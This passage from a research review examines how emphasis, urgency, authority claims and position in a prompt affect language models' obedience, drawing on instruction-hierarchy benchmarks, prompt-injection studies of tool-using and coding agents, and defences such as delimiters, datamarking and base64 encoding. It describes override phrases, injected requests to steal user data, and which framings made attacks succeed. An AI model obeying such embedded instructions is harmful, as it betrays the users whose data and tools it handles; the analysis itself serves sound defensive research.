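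Zhang and colleagues conclude that an instruction's tone influences models when only its rank should. But stricter wording also changes the task. A model told to translate a passage can also list its verbs without disobeying, but a model told to output only the translation can't. The scores partly reflect this difference, because they penalise a model that completes both tasks.

That cannot explain most of the failures, however. In 61% of the errors in the extraction, generation and classification tasks, the model followed only the lower-ranked instruction, and in 9% it completed both. Strict wording probably did change which instruction the model chose, but these data cannot separate the effect of its tone from that of its added demand.

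The order of instructions also had a large effect. In a test with formatting rules, models scored 17.7 on average when the system message set the rule and the user's latest message contradicted it, but 84.2 when the latest message set the rule and an earlier one contradicted it. Models had learned to follow the newest request, which is usually sensible when a user changes their mind. But lower-ranked text tends to come later in a prompt, so it has an advantage regardless of its tone.

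### Telling the model that a rule always applies

The conflicts in *Control Illusion* are simpler, and a program can check which rule the model followed. Geng, Li and colleagues combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". They put one rule in the system message and the other in the user's message with the task, then swapped the rules, which gave 1,200 cases. In the emphasised version, the system message also included an instruction that the model must always follow the rule in that message.

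The table shows how often the models obeyed only the system message's rule. The last column comes from the 2025 version of *Control Illusion*, in which the researchers labelled the two rules constraints 1 and 2 and stated in the system message which should take priority.

| Model | Plain | "Must always follow" | Labelled rules with a stated order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 38.7% |
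| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 32.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 49.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 63.8% | 71.4% |

Emphasis helped all six models, by about 2 to 18 points. In longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, it helped five of them, by at most about 7 points. Even in the best result with emphasis, the model followed the other rule instead of the system's, or followed neither, in more than a third of cases.

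The extra sentence may have worked by resolving an ambiguity. An instruction in the system message to write at least ten sentences could be a fixed requirement or a default that users may change. If a user then asks for a short post, a model that writes four sentences has made a reasonable guess about what the operator wants. The word "always" makes clear that the rule is fixed. Stating this calmly might work just as well.

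The results for labelled rules support this reading. For all six models, labelling the rules and stating clearly which should win worked better than insistent wording. When the prompt stated the order of priority but didn't label the rules, GPT-4o obeyed the primary rule in only 36.6% of cases, fewer than with no guidance. Stating the order in the user's message worked about as well as stating it in the system message, or better, so the system role itself added little authority.

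Operators can seldom use this technique in full because they don't write the user's message and so can't label its contents. A general statement of rank is easier to write but less useful. When Zhang and colleagues added their benchmark's whole ranking to the system message, Llama-3.1-70B's average rose only from 14.0 to 17.1, and GPT-4o's score on the extraction, generation and classification tasks fell from 71.7 to 65.7. The contrast suggests that models applied a ranking of two named rules more easily than a ranking of roles.

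The models also rarely mentioned the conflict. The share of responses that did ranged from 0.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 20.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12.0% of responses. In those responses, it followed only the lower-ranked rule 0.7% of the time and satisfied neither rule about half the time.

### The chief executive and the intern

Geng, Li and colleagues also tested the effect of claimed social standing. They put both rules in one user message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern. Other versions contrasted a paper in *Nature* with a personal blog, and a large majority of experts with a minority. They tested three models and calculated how often responses followed the rule with the stronger backing, counting only responses that satisfied exactly one rule.

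| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

They conclude that social hierarchies influence models more strongly than the system and user roles do, perhaps because models absorb these hierarchies from ordinary text long before they learn about roles. Every social framing scored higher than the role in the same row, but this comparison is weaker evidence than it appears.

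Each rule had the stronger backing in half of the cases, so a model that ignored the backing would score about 50%. With the chief executive framing, Qwen2.5-7B scored close to that, at 54.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well below it, at 32.4%, which, taken at face value, means it followed the intern's rule more often than the chief executive's. Only the expert-majority framing clearly influenced all three models, though GPT-4o mini also responded to the other two.

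The system role's low scores need a different explanation. They are also below 50%, so the models favoured the user's rule over the system's. The user's rule came later and sat beside the task, and IHEval's results show how much a late position can help. Position didn't favour either rule in the social-framing tests, because both rules were in the same message and the researchers varied their order. *Control Illusion* tests roles and social framings separately, so it doesn't show which has the stronger effect. A direct test would give the lower-ranked instruction the stronger social framing and measure which instruction the model obeyed.

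### A few words before an instruction

*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives the best measurements of verbal emphasis. The team wrote 400 short introductions to an instruction, averaging eight words and containing no formatting such as delimiters. Some claimed urgency or authority, some appealed to friendship or guilt, and others presented the request as fiction. The researchers paired 50 harmless instructions with their opposites, such as arguing that remote work raises productivity and arguing that it lowers it. They put both instructions in a single user message, with the introduction before the second.

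With no introduction, the models usually tried to satisfy both instructions, which gave the researchers a neutral baseline for detecting a shift in either direction. As a control, they also inserted meaningless Latin-like filler text of similar length. The table shows how often each model followed only the second instruction.

| Model | No introduction | Filler text | Urgency or distress | Claim of official status | All introductions |
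|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 2.0% | 12.0% | 47.7% | 58.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.0% | 42.1% | 70.4% | 79.5% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.0% | 42.1% | 66.0% | 74.4% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.0% | 21.3% | 51.5% | 64.4% | 44.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0% | 14.2% | 24.1% | 34.1% | 26.6% |

The filler text alone raised the average from 3.8% to 26.3%, and meaningful introductions raised it to 46.9%. About half of the total increase therefore came from putting text before the instruction, regardless of the text's meaning. The filler may have worked like a delimiter, since the Qwen models sometimes copied it into their answers as a heading. Without this control, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of persuasion.

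Urgent introductions still outperformed the filler in every model, by 10 to 36 points. This is the clearest evidence here that tone itself matters, because a claim to be in a crisis does not include an order to ignore the other instruction. Some of the other successful introductions did include one, such as those that ordered the model to make the request its sole focus. These add a demand, as IHEval's strict instructions do. They were among the three strongest types, along with claims of official status and reminders of past kindness towards the model.

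The types of introduction ranked similarly across the five models. Excluding Mistral-7B, the rank correlations between pairs of models were all at least 0.78. Hypothetical scenarios and appeals to what others did were the least effective. The second result seems to contradict *Control Illusion*, in which majority support had the strongest effect, but the wording probably explains the difference. *Control Illusion* gave models a reason to prefer one instruction by citing 90% of surveyed experts in support of it, while an example from the later study only mentions that most AI assistants can do the task.

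Individual phrasings also differed widely in effect. With the ten best introductions, models followed only the second instruction 74% to 85% of the time, compared with less than 11% with the ten worst. In early trials, introductions placed before the first instruction produced much less variation, so the researchers always placed them before the second. These percentages therefore apply to emphasis in a favourable position.

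### Can tone outweigh rank?

These studies show that tone can decide between two instructions of equal rank, and that stricter wording can help a lower-ranked instruction win. The averages in IHEval do not show that tone outweighs rank. That would require a model that normally follows the higher-ranked instruction but stops when the lower-ranked one becomes more forceful. In the strictness comparison, the higher-ranked task scored only between 22.2 and 31.8 with plain wording on both sides, so the models on average already gave little priority to rank. GPT-4o did follow the higher-ranked instruction in most cases, but the published comparison averages the models together and does not show how strictness affected GPT-4o.

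A better test would take two conflicting instructions and vary their rank and tone independently. It would try each instruction in the system message and in the user's message, with plain wording, with forceful wording, and with filler text to control for added length. The forceful version would claim urgency or importance without adding a new demand. If a model nearly always obeyed the system message regardless of tone, the claim would not hold for that model.

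The results so far don't show whether it fails for leading models released in 2026. IHEval and *Control Illusion* tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the study of short introductions used open models from 2025 or earlier and did not vary rank. GPT-4o's lead in IHEval, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy, suggests that training can make models give more weight to rank. But Anthropic's warning about forceful prompts suggests that a model can become more responsive to the system prompt and still overreact to its tone.

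## Insistent wording in embedded instructions

Insistent wording can make a model more or less likely to obey an embedded instruction, although tone should make no difference because the instruction has no authority. Wording that claims priority made most older models more likely to answer harmless questions hidden in data, and as of late 2026 claims of urgency still help attackers against some coding agents. An order to disregard earlier instructions strengthens an attack on some models and weakens it on others. Researchers have rarely tested capital letters separately from the words around them.

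### A question with a telltale answer

Zverev and colleagues built a dataset called SEP ("Should it be Executed or Processed?") to measure how well models keep instructions apart from data. Each of its 9,160 cases has a task, some data, a simple question unrelated to either, and a witness, which is a word that should appear in the output only if the model answered the question. In one case, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a poorly received product launch, the question asks what a group of crows is called, and the witness is "murder".

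The tester runs each case twice. One run adds the question to the task, where the model should answer it, and the other adds it to the data, where the model should treat it as more text to analyse. The tester places the question at the beginning or the end at random, so that position doesn't favour either run.

This procedure approximates a more general definition. Zverev and colleagues describe a model as a function *g* with one argument for instructions and one for data. For a task *s*, data *d* and question *x*, separation is the expected value of

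𝒟(*g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*)),

where + joins two strings and 𝒟 measures how much two distributions of outputs differ. If a model merely glued its two arguments together, both runs would give it the same text and the score would be zero. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, because the set of possible outputs is far too large and companies often don't reveal output probabilities. Looking for the witness replaces it with a yes-or-no check on the output.

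Let *I* be the set of cases in which the witness appears when the question is in the instructions, *D* the set in which it appears when the question is in the data, and *n* the total number of cases. The two scores are then

utility = |*I*| / *n* and separation = |*I* ∖ *D*| / |*I*|,

where *I* ∖ *D* means the cases in *I* that are not in *D*. Dividing by |*I*| is the correction for models that can't answer the questions.

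An April 2024 version of GPT-4 had a utility of 83.3% and a separation score of 20.8%. It therefore answered about 7,630 of the 9,160 questions when they were in its instructions. When those same 7,630 questions were in the data, it ignored about 1,590 and answered about 6,040.

These figures come from the basic version of the test, which puts the task in the system message and the data in the user's message, without tags or warnings. Users normally give instructions, so a model that answers a question in the user's message has not made an obvious mistake, as Zverev and colleagues acknowledge. Putting the same question in a web page or a tool result would be a stricter test.

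A muddled response can also count as an answer if it contains the witness. In one published failure, the task was to clarify the pronouns in a passage about two men, and the planted question was about the main use of a bed. GPT-3.5 wrote that one of the men used a bed for sleeping. The model had partly treated the question as text to rewrite, but its output contained the witness.

### Neutral and insistent questions

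Each case uses a question chosen at random from SEP's plain questions and their more insistent rewrites, so the dataset divides into a neutral part and an insistent part. The table gives the separation score for each part. A lower score means the model answered more of the questions it should have left unanswered.

| Model | Neutral | Insistent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | 61.0% | 29.5% | −31.5 |
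| GPT-4 | 37.3% | 8.3% | −29.0 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 39.0% | 23.2% | −15.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 63.4% | 51.6% | −11.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 18.9% | 8.1% | −10.8 |
| Zephyr (7B) | 35.7% | 24.9% | −10.8 |
| Starling (7B) | 19.5% | 9.1% | −10.4 |
| Gemma-2B | 72.9% | 73.4% | +0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.2% | 57.8% | +2.6 |

Insistence lowered separation by more than ten points in seven of the nine models, meaning that they answered more of the questions embedded in the data. GPT-4, for example, answered 62.7% of the neutral questions and 91.7% of the insistent ones, counting only questions it also answered when asked directly. The change for Gemma-2B is well within the margin of error. The change for GPT-3.5 is only about twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that insistence ever makes a model less likely to answer embedded questions in this test.

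GPT-3.5 did respond to where the question was placed. Its separation score was 66.2% when the question came before the data and 47.0% when it came after, a bigger gap than GPT-4's (28.6% against 13.1%). Position changed Llama-2's score by only about four points, far less than insistence did.

Zverev and colleagues conclude that urgent wording makes a model less able to process instructions without carrying them out. The published averages suggest that it also made GPT-4 less likely to skip a stray question that it was supposed to answer. GPT-4's overall separation score of 20.8% is an average of 37.3% for neutral questions and 8.3% for insistent ones, weighted by how many of each kind it answered when they were in its own instructions. Insistent questions must therefore make up about 57% of the questions it answered there. If the random draw produced equal numbers of both kinds, GPT-4 answered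 roughly 72% of the neutral questions and 95% of the insistent ones in its instructions.

The insistent questions test wording rather than capital letters. The examples that Zverev and colleagues print are in ordinary type and describe the question as a priority to be answered in addition to the main task. This wording both claims importance and specifies how to combine the two requests. The extra words also separate the question from the data, and SEP has no filler condition like the one Geng and colleagues used. SEP's results show that the insistent wording makes models answer more often, but not how much of the increase comes from the claim of priority.

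### The same prefix with opposite effects

SEP's questions are harmless, whereas *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested emphasis on harmful requests to agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a bank account. The user asks for something ordinary, such as reviews of a dentist, and the tool returns text that contains an attacker's request. The benchmark combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker requests, for 1,054 cases. Thirty of the attacker requests would harm the user directly, for example by unlocking a door, and the other 32 would steal data.

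Each case has a plain condition and an enhanced one, which adds a fixed prefix to the same request. The prefix contains a capitalised importance marker with exclamation marks, followed by orders to ignore all previous instructions and strictly obey the next one. Counting only valid responses, the prefix raised the attack success rate for 19 of the 20 agents in the main results (all except Claude 2).

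A later paper, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), tested four newer models under both conditions. The table shows its results below three from the original study. The two studies set up their agents differently, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Model | Plain request | With the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, given tools through its prompt | 23.6% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned to use tools | 6.6% | 7.1% |
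| Claude 2 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.3% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 5.8% |

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, the prefix halved the success rate on GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B but raised it on the other two models. The paper describes the prefix as less effective on recent models, but a model's age cannot be the whole explanation. The two Qwen3 models are from the same family, yet the success rate fell on one and rose on the other.

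Zhan and colleagues suggest that the prefix makes the model both more likely to follow the request and more likely to detect that something is wrong. They checked this by counting responses with words such as "privacy" or "permission", which suggest that the agent detected a risk. The prefix made such responses more common for every agent they examined, including those that obeyed more often overall. A keyword count is crude, but this pattern is what one would expect if both effects are real and their balance differs between models.

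The benchmark always used the same prefix, so it can't show which part persuades the model and which part alerts it. Other standard attack texts have this problem too. The "ignore" attack in *Robustness via Referencing* (2025), a paper on defences, combines an order to forget the previous instruction with a claim of urgency, so its success rates don't show the effect of either element alone.

### Taking the prefix apart

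In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested the importance marker separately from the order to ignore earlier instructions. They used Jev, a commercial model that takes a description of a situation and a list of possible actions, and returns one action and a probability for each option instead of writing text. Wu and Lim rebuilt the 510 direct-harm cases from *InjecAgent* in this format, with the attacker's action as one of three choices. They ran each wording five times per case, or 2,550 calls per wording.

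The table shows how much each wording raised the average probability of the attacker's action, compared with a tool result with no attack. It also shows how often Jev chose that action.

| Wording of the attacker's request | Rise in probability | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.043 | 51 |
| With the importance marker | 0.037 | 56 |
| With the override phrase | 0.011 | 0 |
| With both | 0.009 | 0 |
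| Rewritten in natural conversational wording | 0.037 | 34 |

The importance marker lowered the attacker's probability by 0.006 compared with the plain request (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.010). The conversational rewrite, an ordinary change of phrasing, lowered it by about as much. The override phrase lowered it by 0.032 (0.014 to 0.060) and removed about three-quarters of the attack's effect. Adding the importance marker to the override phrase changed almost nothing.

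The counts of chosen actions are less informative than the probabilities because even the plain request succeeded in only 2.0% of calls, and the successes all came from one attacker goal, an emergency-dispatch request. With that goal removed, the override phrase still lowered the average probability by 0.020. The probability changed little in most cases and fell substantially in a minority.

In the original study, the complete prefix raised GPT-4's success rate on these same 510 cases from 14.7% to 33.3%. Jev reacted very differently, but it is also a different type of model. GPT-4 could write anything and call a tool, while Jev had to pick one action from a list. Wu and Lim tested only one version of one proprietary system, and their results don't show why Jev reacted as it did.

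The experiment separated two parts of a familiar attack text, but each part combines more than one feature. The importance marker consists of a word, capital letters and exclamation marks, and the override phrase includes the demand for strict obedience. The results show that the two parts can have very different effects, but not whether capitals alone have any effect.

A similar ordering appears in models that write text. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports results for two fixed attack texts on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents with tools for banking, travel and office work. A text built around ignoring previous instructions succeeded in 2.2% of cases on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 6.2% on GPT-4o mini. One framed as an important message succeeded in 8.0% and 22.9%. However, the second text is also written as if by the user, addresses the model directly and says that the model can return to its original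 task afterwards. There was also no plain version for comparison, so these figures can't show whether the override phrase weakened the attack.

### Twenty trials per framing

GPT-4o mini also appears in a direct comparison of tone by Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*. He wrote 20 scenarios in which the first tool result contains a request to do something harmful, such as sending the user's calendar to an outsider. He then presented the same request in four ways:

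| Framing | Successful attacks out of 20 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, a plain note asking for the action | 5 | 25% |
| Helpful, a claim that the action benefits the user | 11 | 55% |
| Authority, a claim of official or urgent status | 12 | 60% |
| Persona, a statement that the model is in a special mode | 15 | 75% |

The authority framing succeeded more than twice as often as the neutral one, but the test is inconclusive. If the two framings were equally effective, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one experiment in twenty (*p* = 0.054). The 95% confidence intervals run from 39% to 78% for authority and from 11% to 47% for neutral. Rashidi calculates that his design had about a 67% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, and that he would have needed about 28 trials per framing to raise that chance to 80%.

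His choice of test adds to the uncertainty because it treats the two sets of 20 trials as unrelated, although both used the same scenarios. A paired test would count how many scenarios changed outcome in each direction. If seven attacks succeeded only with the authority framing and none only with the neutral one, *p* would be 0.016, but if the numbers were nine and two, it would be 0.065.

Rashidi also reports that no pair of framings differed significantly, but he compared the other framings only with authority. Comparing persona (15 successes) with neutral (5) gives a *p*-value of about 0.004, so framing probably did affect GPT-4o mini's responses. However, the persona framing assigns the model a role, so this result is little evidence about the effect of urgency or importance.

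Even a larger version of this study would leave the cause unclear, because the authority texts differ from the neutral ones in several ways. They use capitals, are presented as coming from a system or an administrator, and sometimes include an override notice. The neutral text introduces the extra action with "also", which leaves the user's task in place.

Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of the authority-framed requests in a separate part of the study. In 9 of the 20 trials that placed the request in the first tool result, it called no tools and so never received the request. Rashidi tested it only with the authority framing, so the result doesn't show whether tone affects it. However, *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents, recorded successful injection attacks on the model in 8.4% of runs.

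### Urgency against current agents

*The Long Con on the Web* (2026), which tested fraudulent web content on coding agents, provides the best recent evidence that urgency helps an attacker. The complete attack combined five persuasive elements, and the researchers removed one at a time across 56 test environments. Removing the urgent wording lowered the attack's success rate from 67.9% to 48.0% on ZCode (running GLM-5.3-Flash) and from 85.7% to 21.0% on Codex (running GPT-5.5).

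Removing any one of the five elements lowered the rate on Codex by more than 56 points. The five drops add up to 321 points, far more than the 85.7 points the rate could fall, so the elements must have depended on one another. The drops from removing urgency therefore don't measure what urgency would achieve by itself. Urgency was a necessary part of a convincing story, and a bare claim of urgency in front of an unrelated request might do much less.

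Still, these results rule out the idea that current models have simply learned to distrust urgent text. The urgent text in this attack came with official-looking branding and an apparent policy, which gave the agent a reason to believe it. The importance marker in the Jev study had no such support and made almost no difference.

### Why the direction changes

*SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection methods, offers a reason why emphasis should help an attacker. Models learn from human writing, in which people respond to authority and urgency, and later training rewards the models for being helpful. This explanation fits the results from SEP and the attack on coding agents, but it can't explain why the same prefix would make GPT-4o less likely to obey.

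One possible explanation is training on known attacks, which can teach a model to recognise familiar ones, as Ye and colleagues noted. The training examples probably include orders to ignore previous instructions, because that phrase has been common in published attacks since 2022. *Indirect Prompt Injections* favours this explanation. It would explain why the familiar override phrase backfired in the Jev study while the importance marker had little effect, though Wu and Lim give no information about Jev's training. It would also explain why SEP's insistent questions, which contain no such phrase, triggered no resistance.

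This explanation is hard to reconcile with the same paper's claim that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could not have trained on the benchmarks or their attack formats, because the models' knowledge ends in October and December 2023 respectively and the benchmarks came out in 2024. The claim may be true of the benchmarks, but not of the format, because Zhan and colleagues took their prefix from attacks already in circulation. A knowledge cutoff also doesn't show what examples a developer used in later safety training. So the dates don't rule out the explanation, although Llama 3.3 evidently did not learn to distrust the phrase.

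Models may instead react to open conflict with their task. A plain request in a tool result can pass for a step the user wanted. *INFUSE* reports that GPT-5 often treated embedded instructions as legitimate prerequisites and carried them out alongside the user's task, which it completed in 94.3% of attacked runs. An order to abandon earlier instructions can't pass for such a step. SEP's insistent wording still can, because the model can answer the question and do its task. Under this explanation, the model only has to detect that text contradicts the user's request, without having memorised a particular phrase.

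The effect of emphasis may also depend on whether the request is harmful. Emphasis draws attention to the text that follows, which may lead a model to refuse a request to unlock a door but gives it no reason to refuse a question about crows. Harm alone isn't enough to make emphasis backfire, because urgent wording helped a harmful attack succeed against Codex. But that attack disguised its purpose, while many requests in *InjecAgent* are openly harmful.

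Weak models may need another explanation. Qwen3-8B followed only 1.1% of the plain requests, perhaps because it overlooked them or failed to form a valid tool call. If it overlooked them, an insistent prefix could help just by making the requests more noticeable, much as insistence seems to have helped GPT-4 answer questions in its own instructions.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

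We can't use the existing studies to choose between these accounts because harm and wording vary together. SEP combines harmless questions with claims of priority, and *InjecAgent* combines harmful requests with an override phrase. A better test would vary harm and wording independently on the same models and data.

A test could use two versions of Maria's email, one with her harmless request for a restaurant and one with a harmful request to forward the user's mailbox to an unknown address. Each request would appear on its own, after a familiar override phrase, and after an order that means the same as that phrase but uses words not found in published attacks. The table shows whether each explanation predicts that adding the phrase or the order would lower the request's success rate.

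| Version | Model recognises known phrases | Model notices conflict with its task | Model examines harmful requests more closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar override | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Harmful, unfamiliar override | Not lower | Lower | Lower |
| Harmless, familiar override | Lower | Lower | Not lower |
| Harmless, unfamiliar override | Not lower | Lower | Not lower |

The predictions are the same in every column only for the familiar override with a harmful request, which is the combination in *InjecAgent*. The actual results could reflect a mixture of the explanations, in which case the sizes of the differences would show how much each one contributes.

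To test emphasis itself, the experiment would also need versions with a claim of urgency, the word "important" in lower case, the same word in capitals, and neutral filler of the same length. Neither SEP nor the Jev study compares letter case in this way. Every version should arrive in a tool message, where nothing suggests that the user wrote it.

A tester needs about 390 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference around a success rate of 50%. Pairing the versions on the same emails could reduce that number.

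The most direct way to test whether training on known phrases causes the reversal would be to compare a model before and after it is trained to resist prompt injection. If that training is the cause, a familiar override phrase should help the attacker before it and hurt the attacker afterwards, while an unfamiliar phrase should help in both cases. Developers are best placed to run this test because outsiders rarely have access to both versions of the model.

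## Delimiters around untrusted text

An operator can put tags around Maria's email, mark or encode its words, repeat the task after it, or enclose it in a separator that changes with every request. These prompt-based defences need no access to the model's weights, and some are in commercial use. Microsoft (2025) lists Spotlighting, a family of such methods, among its protections against indirect prompt injection.

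### Tags and a rule

The simplest defence puts a tag before and after the email and adds a sentence telling the model not to follow any instructions between the tags. For this to work, the model has to identify both tags, treat everything between them as the email, and apply the rule when it reaches Maria's request. It can do the first two and still follow her request by suggesting a restaurant.

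Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested the parts of this defence by adding them one at a time. They generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to return only a keyword, and asked models to summarise them. With no defence, the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, was about 60%. A rule against taking instructions from the document barely changed the rate, but then adding symbols around the document, with a sentence explaining them, cut it by about half.

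They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the summary, so a model that wrote a good summary and also obeyed a smaller request would have passed. SEP, the test by Zverev and colleagues that plants simple questions in data, is stricter because it counts an attack as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the output.

Zverev and colleagues wrote 16 prompt templates for SEP. One was empty, and others used tags, plain labels, or descriptions of the data as "read-only" or "non-executable". For each model, they picked the template with the best separation score on 1,000 other examples, then ran SEP with it. The table shows scores without a template and with the chosen one. The last column multiplies separation by utility, which gives the share of all questions that the model answered when they appeared in its instructions but not when they appeared in the data.

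| Model | Separation score | Utility | Handled correctly in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% → 95.3% | 83.3% → 96.6% | 17% → 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% → 89.5% | 79.2% → 83.2% | 45% → 74% |
| Starling (7B) | 14.0% → 39.5% | 86.9% → 91.0% | 12% → 36% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% → 30.8% | 84.8% → 86.2% | 11% → 27% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% → 49.8% | 86.0% → 74.0% | 26% → 37% |
| Zephyr (7B) | 30.0% → 36.3% | 50.4% → 63.1% | 15% → 23% |
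| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% → 62.6% | 83.3% → 59.7% | 37% → 37% |
| Gemma-7B | 56.9% → 56.9% | 46.7% → 46.7% | 27% → 27% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% → 92.4% | 36.7% → 15.3% | 27% → 14% |

GPT-4 improved far more than any other model, although it still answered about 400 questions it should have ignored. Zverev and colleagues caution that GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage because it helped generate the dataset.

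Gemma-2B's separation score is nearly as high, but mostly because its template made it ignore questions wherever they appeared. It handled about half as many questions correctly in both places as before. Llama-2's 18-point gain in separation also disappears in the last column. This could happen because templates were chosen for separation, regardless of utility. Gemma-7B's scores did not change, which suggests that its best template was the empty one.

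### The tag and the sentence that explains it

Most of SEP's templates change the boundary and the explanation together. One of the 16 only labels where the task and the data begin and end, without a rule about obeying either, so its score could have shown the effect of a boundary alone. But the published results include only the best template's score for each model.

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, varied only the explanation and kept the same list of separators. They tested five wordings of the explanation, attacking a GPT-3.5 summariser more than 300 times under each.

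| What the sentence tells the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The input is between the separators, ignore instructions in it, and give a brief summary (the last part in capitals) | 21% |
| Numbered processing rules: only text between the separators is valid, reject the rest, summarise | 25% |
| A capitalised warning that the input is between the separators and that the model must not follow instructions there | about 46% |
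| Summarise the text between the separators and disregard any commands from the user | about 46% |
| The space between the separators is the valid input zone, external commands are an emergency, and only a summary is allowed | 95% |

The sentence's wording therefore matters a great deal, even with the same tags. The worst wording may have failed because it lacks a warning that the zone could contain commands. A model could reasonably interpret "external" to mean outside the zone. The comparison has no undefended baseline, so we can't tell whether that wording was useless or harmful.

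Wang and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that operators should capitalise critical instructions. The best wording uses capitals, but so do the worst and one of the two in between. To isolate the effect of capitals, they would have needed to test the best wording in lower case as well.

They also tested 100 separators, from single brackets to emoji, against 20 strong attacks. They kept 20 that let through fewer than 20% of attacks and had a language model write variations of the best ones, which produced 84 separators that each let through at most 10%. The strongest separators had at least ten characters, repeated simple keyboard symbols and included words such as BEGIN and END. Length mattered more than the choice of symbol, and no emoji separator got below 10%.

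This is useful evidence that how a boundary looks matters, but the attack success rates for individual separators are probably too low. Wang and colleagues chose the separators for their performance against particular attacks, which makes them more likely to have picked separators that did well partly by luck. With the best separators and the best wording, attacks from a broader set of 1,200 succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama-3.3-70B. In the comparison of sentences, attacks succeeded 21% of the time on GPT-3.5 with the same wording, so the mix of attacks and separators can change the result more than tenfold.

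### Marking or encoding every word

Tags appear only at the edges of a document, so a model may fail to apply them to text in the middle of a long email. Datamarking, the second form of Spotlighting, marks the text throughout. The application replaces every space with an unusual character, so Maria's email begins "Thursday's^meeting^has^moved", and the system prompt explains what the character means. The model can then recognise any part of the email as data without relying on a distant tag, but it must still be able to read the marked text.

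In tests by Hines and colleagues, datamarking lowered the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo from about 50% to 3.1% when the task was to summarise a document. When the task was to answer questions about a document, 8.0% of attacks succeeded on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.0% on GPT-4 with datamarking. GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well on four language benchmarks with marked text as with normal text.

An attacker can avoid this simple version by writing an instruction without spaces, which then receives no marks, so Hines and colleagues recommend inserting marks at random points between tokens. The mark must not appear in the original text. They suggest a private-use Unicode character, which the application can delete from incoming text before adding its own marks. Marks are less suitable for text such as code, where changing a space can alter the meaning.

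Encoding, the third form, makes the data look nothing like an instruction. The application converts the email to base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model must decode the string and perform the task while still treating the decoded text as data. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, encoding cut the attack success rate to 0.0% for summarization and 1.8% for question answering, but the model did much worse on ordinary benchmarks because it had trouble decoding the text accurately. GPT-4 did not have this trouble on most of the benchmarks. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models, which would include many more models today.

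The choice of encoding also matters. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker who writes an instruction in ROT13 can therefore get the application to turn it into plain English. With base64, an attacker would struggle to write an email whose encoded form reads as an English command, because base64 contains no spaces. Hines and colleagues prefer base64 and call it a one-way transformation, but anyone can reverse it. The model has to reverse it to read the text, so the defence still relies on the model not obeying what it decodes.

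Spotlighting performed much worse in a later test. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini 2.0 when a user asked for a summary of a calendar invitation. An instruction embedded in the invitation was meant to make the model copy the user's passport number into an event that the attacker could read. The defence scattered control tokens through the invitation and told the model not to trust instructions between them, but it reduced the attacks' success only marginally.

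The strength of the attacks probably explains much of the difference. Hines and colleagues used variations on one simple instruction to return a keyword. DeepMind used software that rewrote each attack over hundreds or thousands of attempts, and reported the most successful version. The software optimised these attacks against a model without the defence, so they were not designed to defeat Spotlighting. When Shi and colleagues optimised the attacks against each of eight defences, the attacks did at least as well as before in 16 of 24 combinations of defence and attack method.

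### Repeating the task after the data

An operator can also leave the email unchanged and repeat the instruction to summarise it after the email ends, a layout often called a sandwich prompt. The model has to infer that the second copy comes from the operator and applies to the email above. This layout helps the operator because models tend to favour the latest instruction, as IHEval's results showed.

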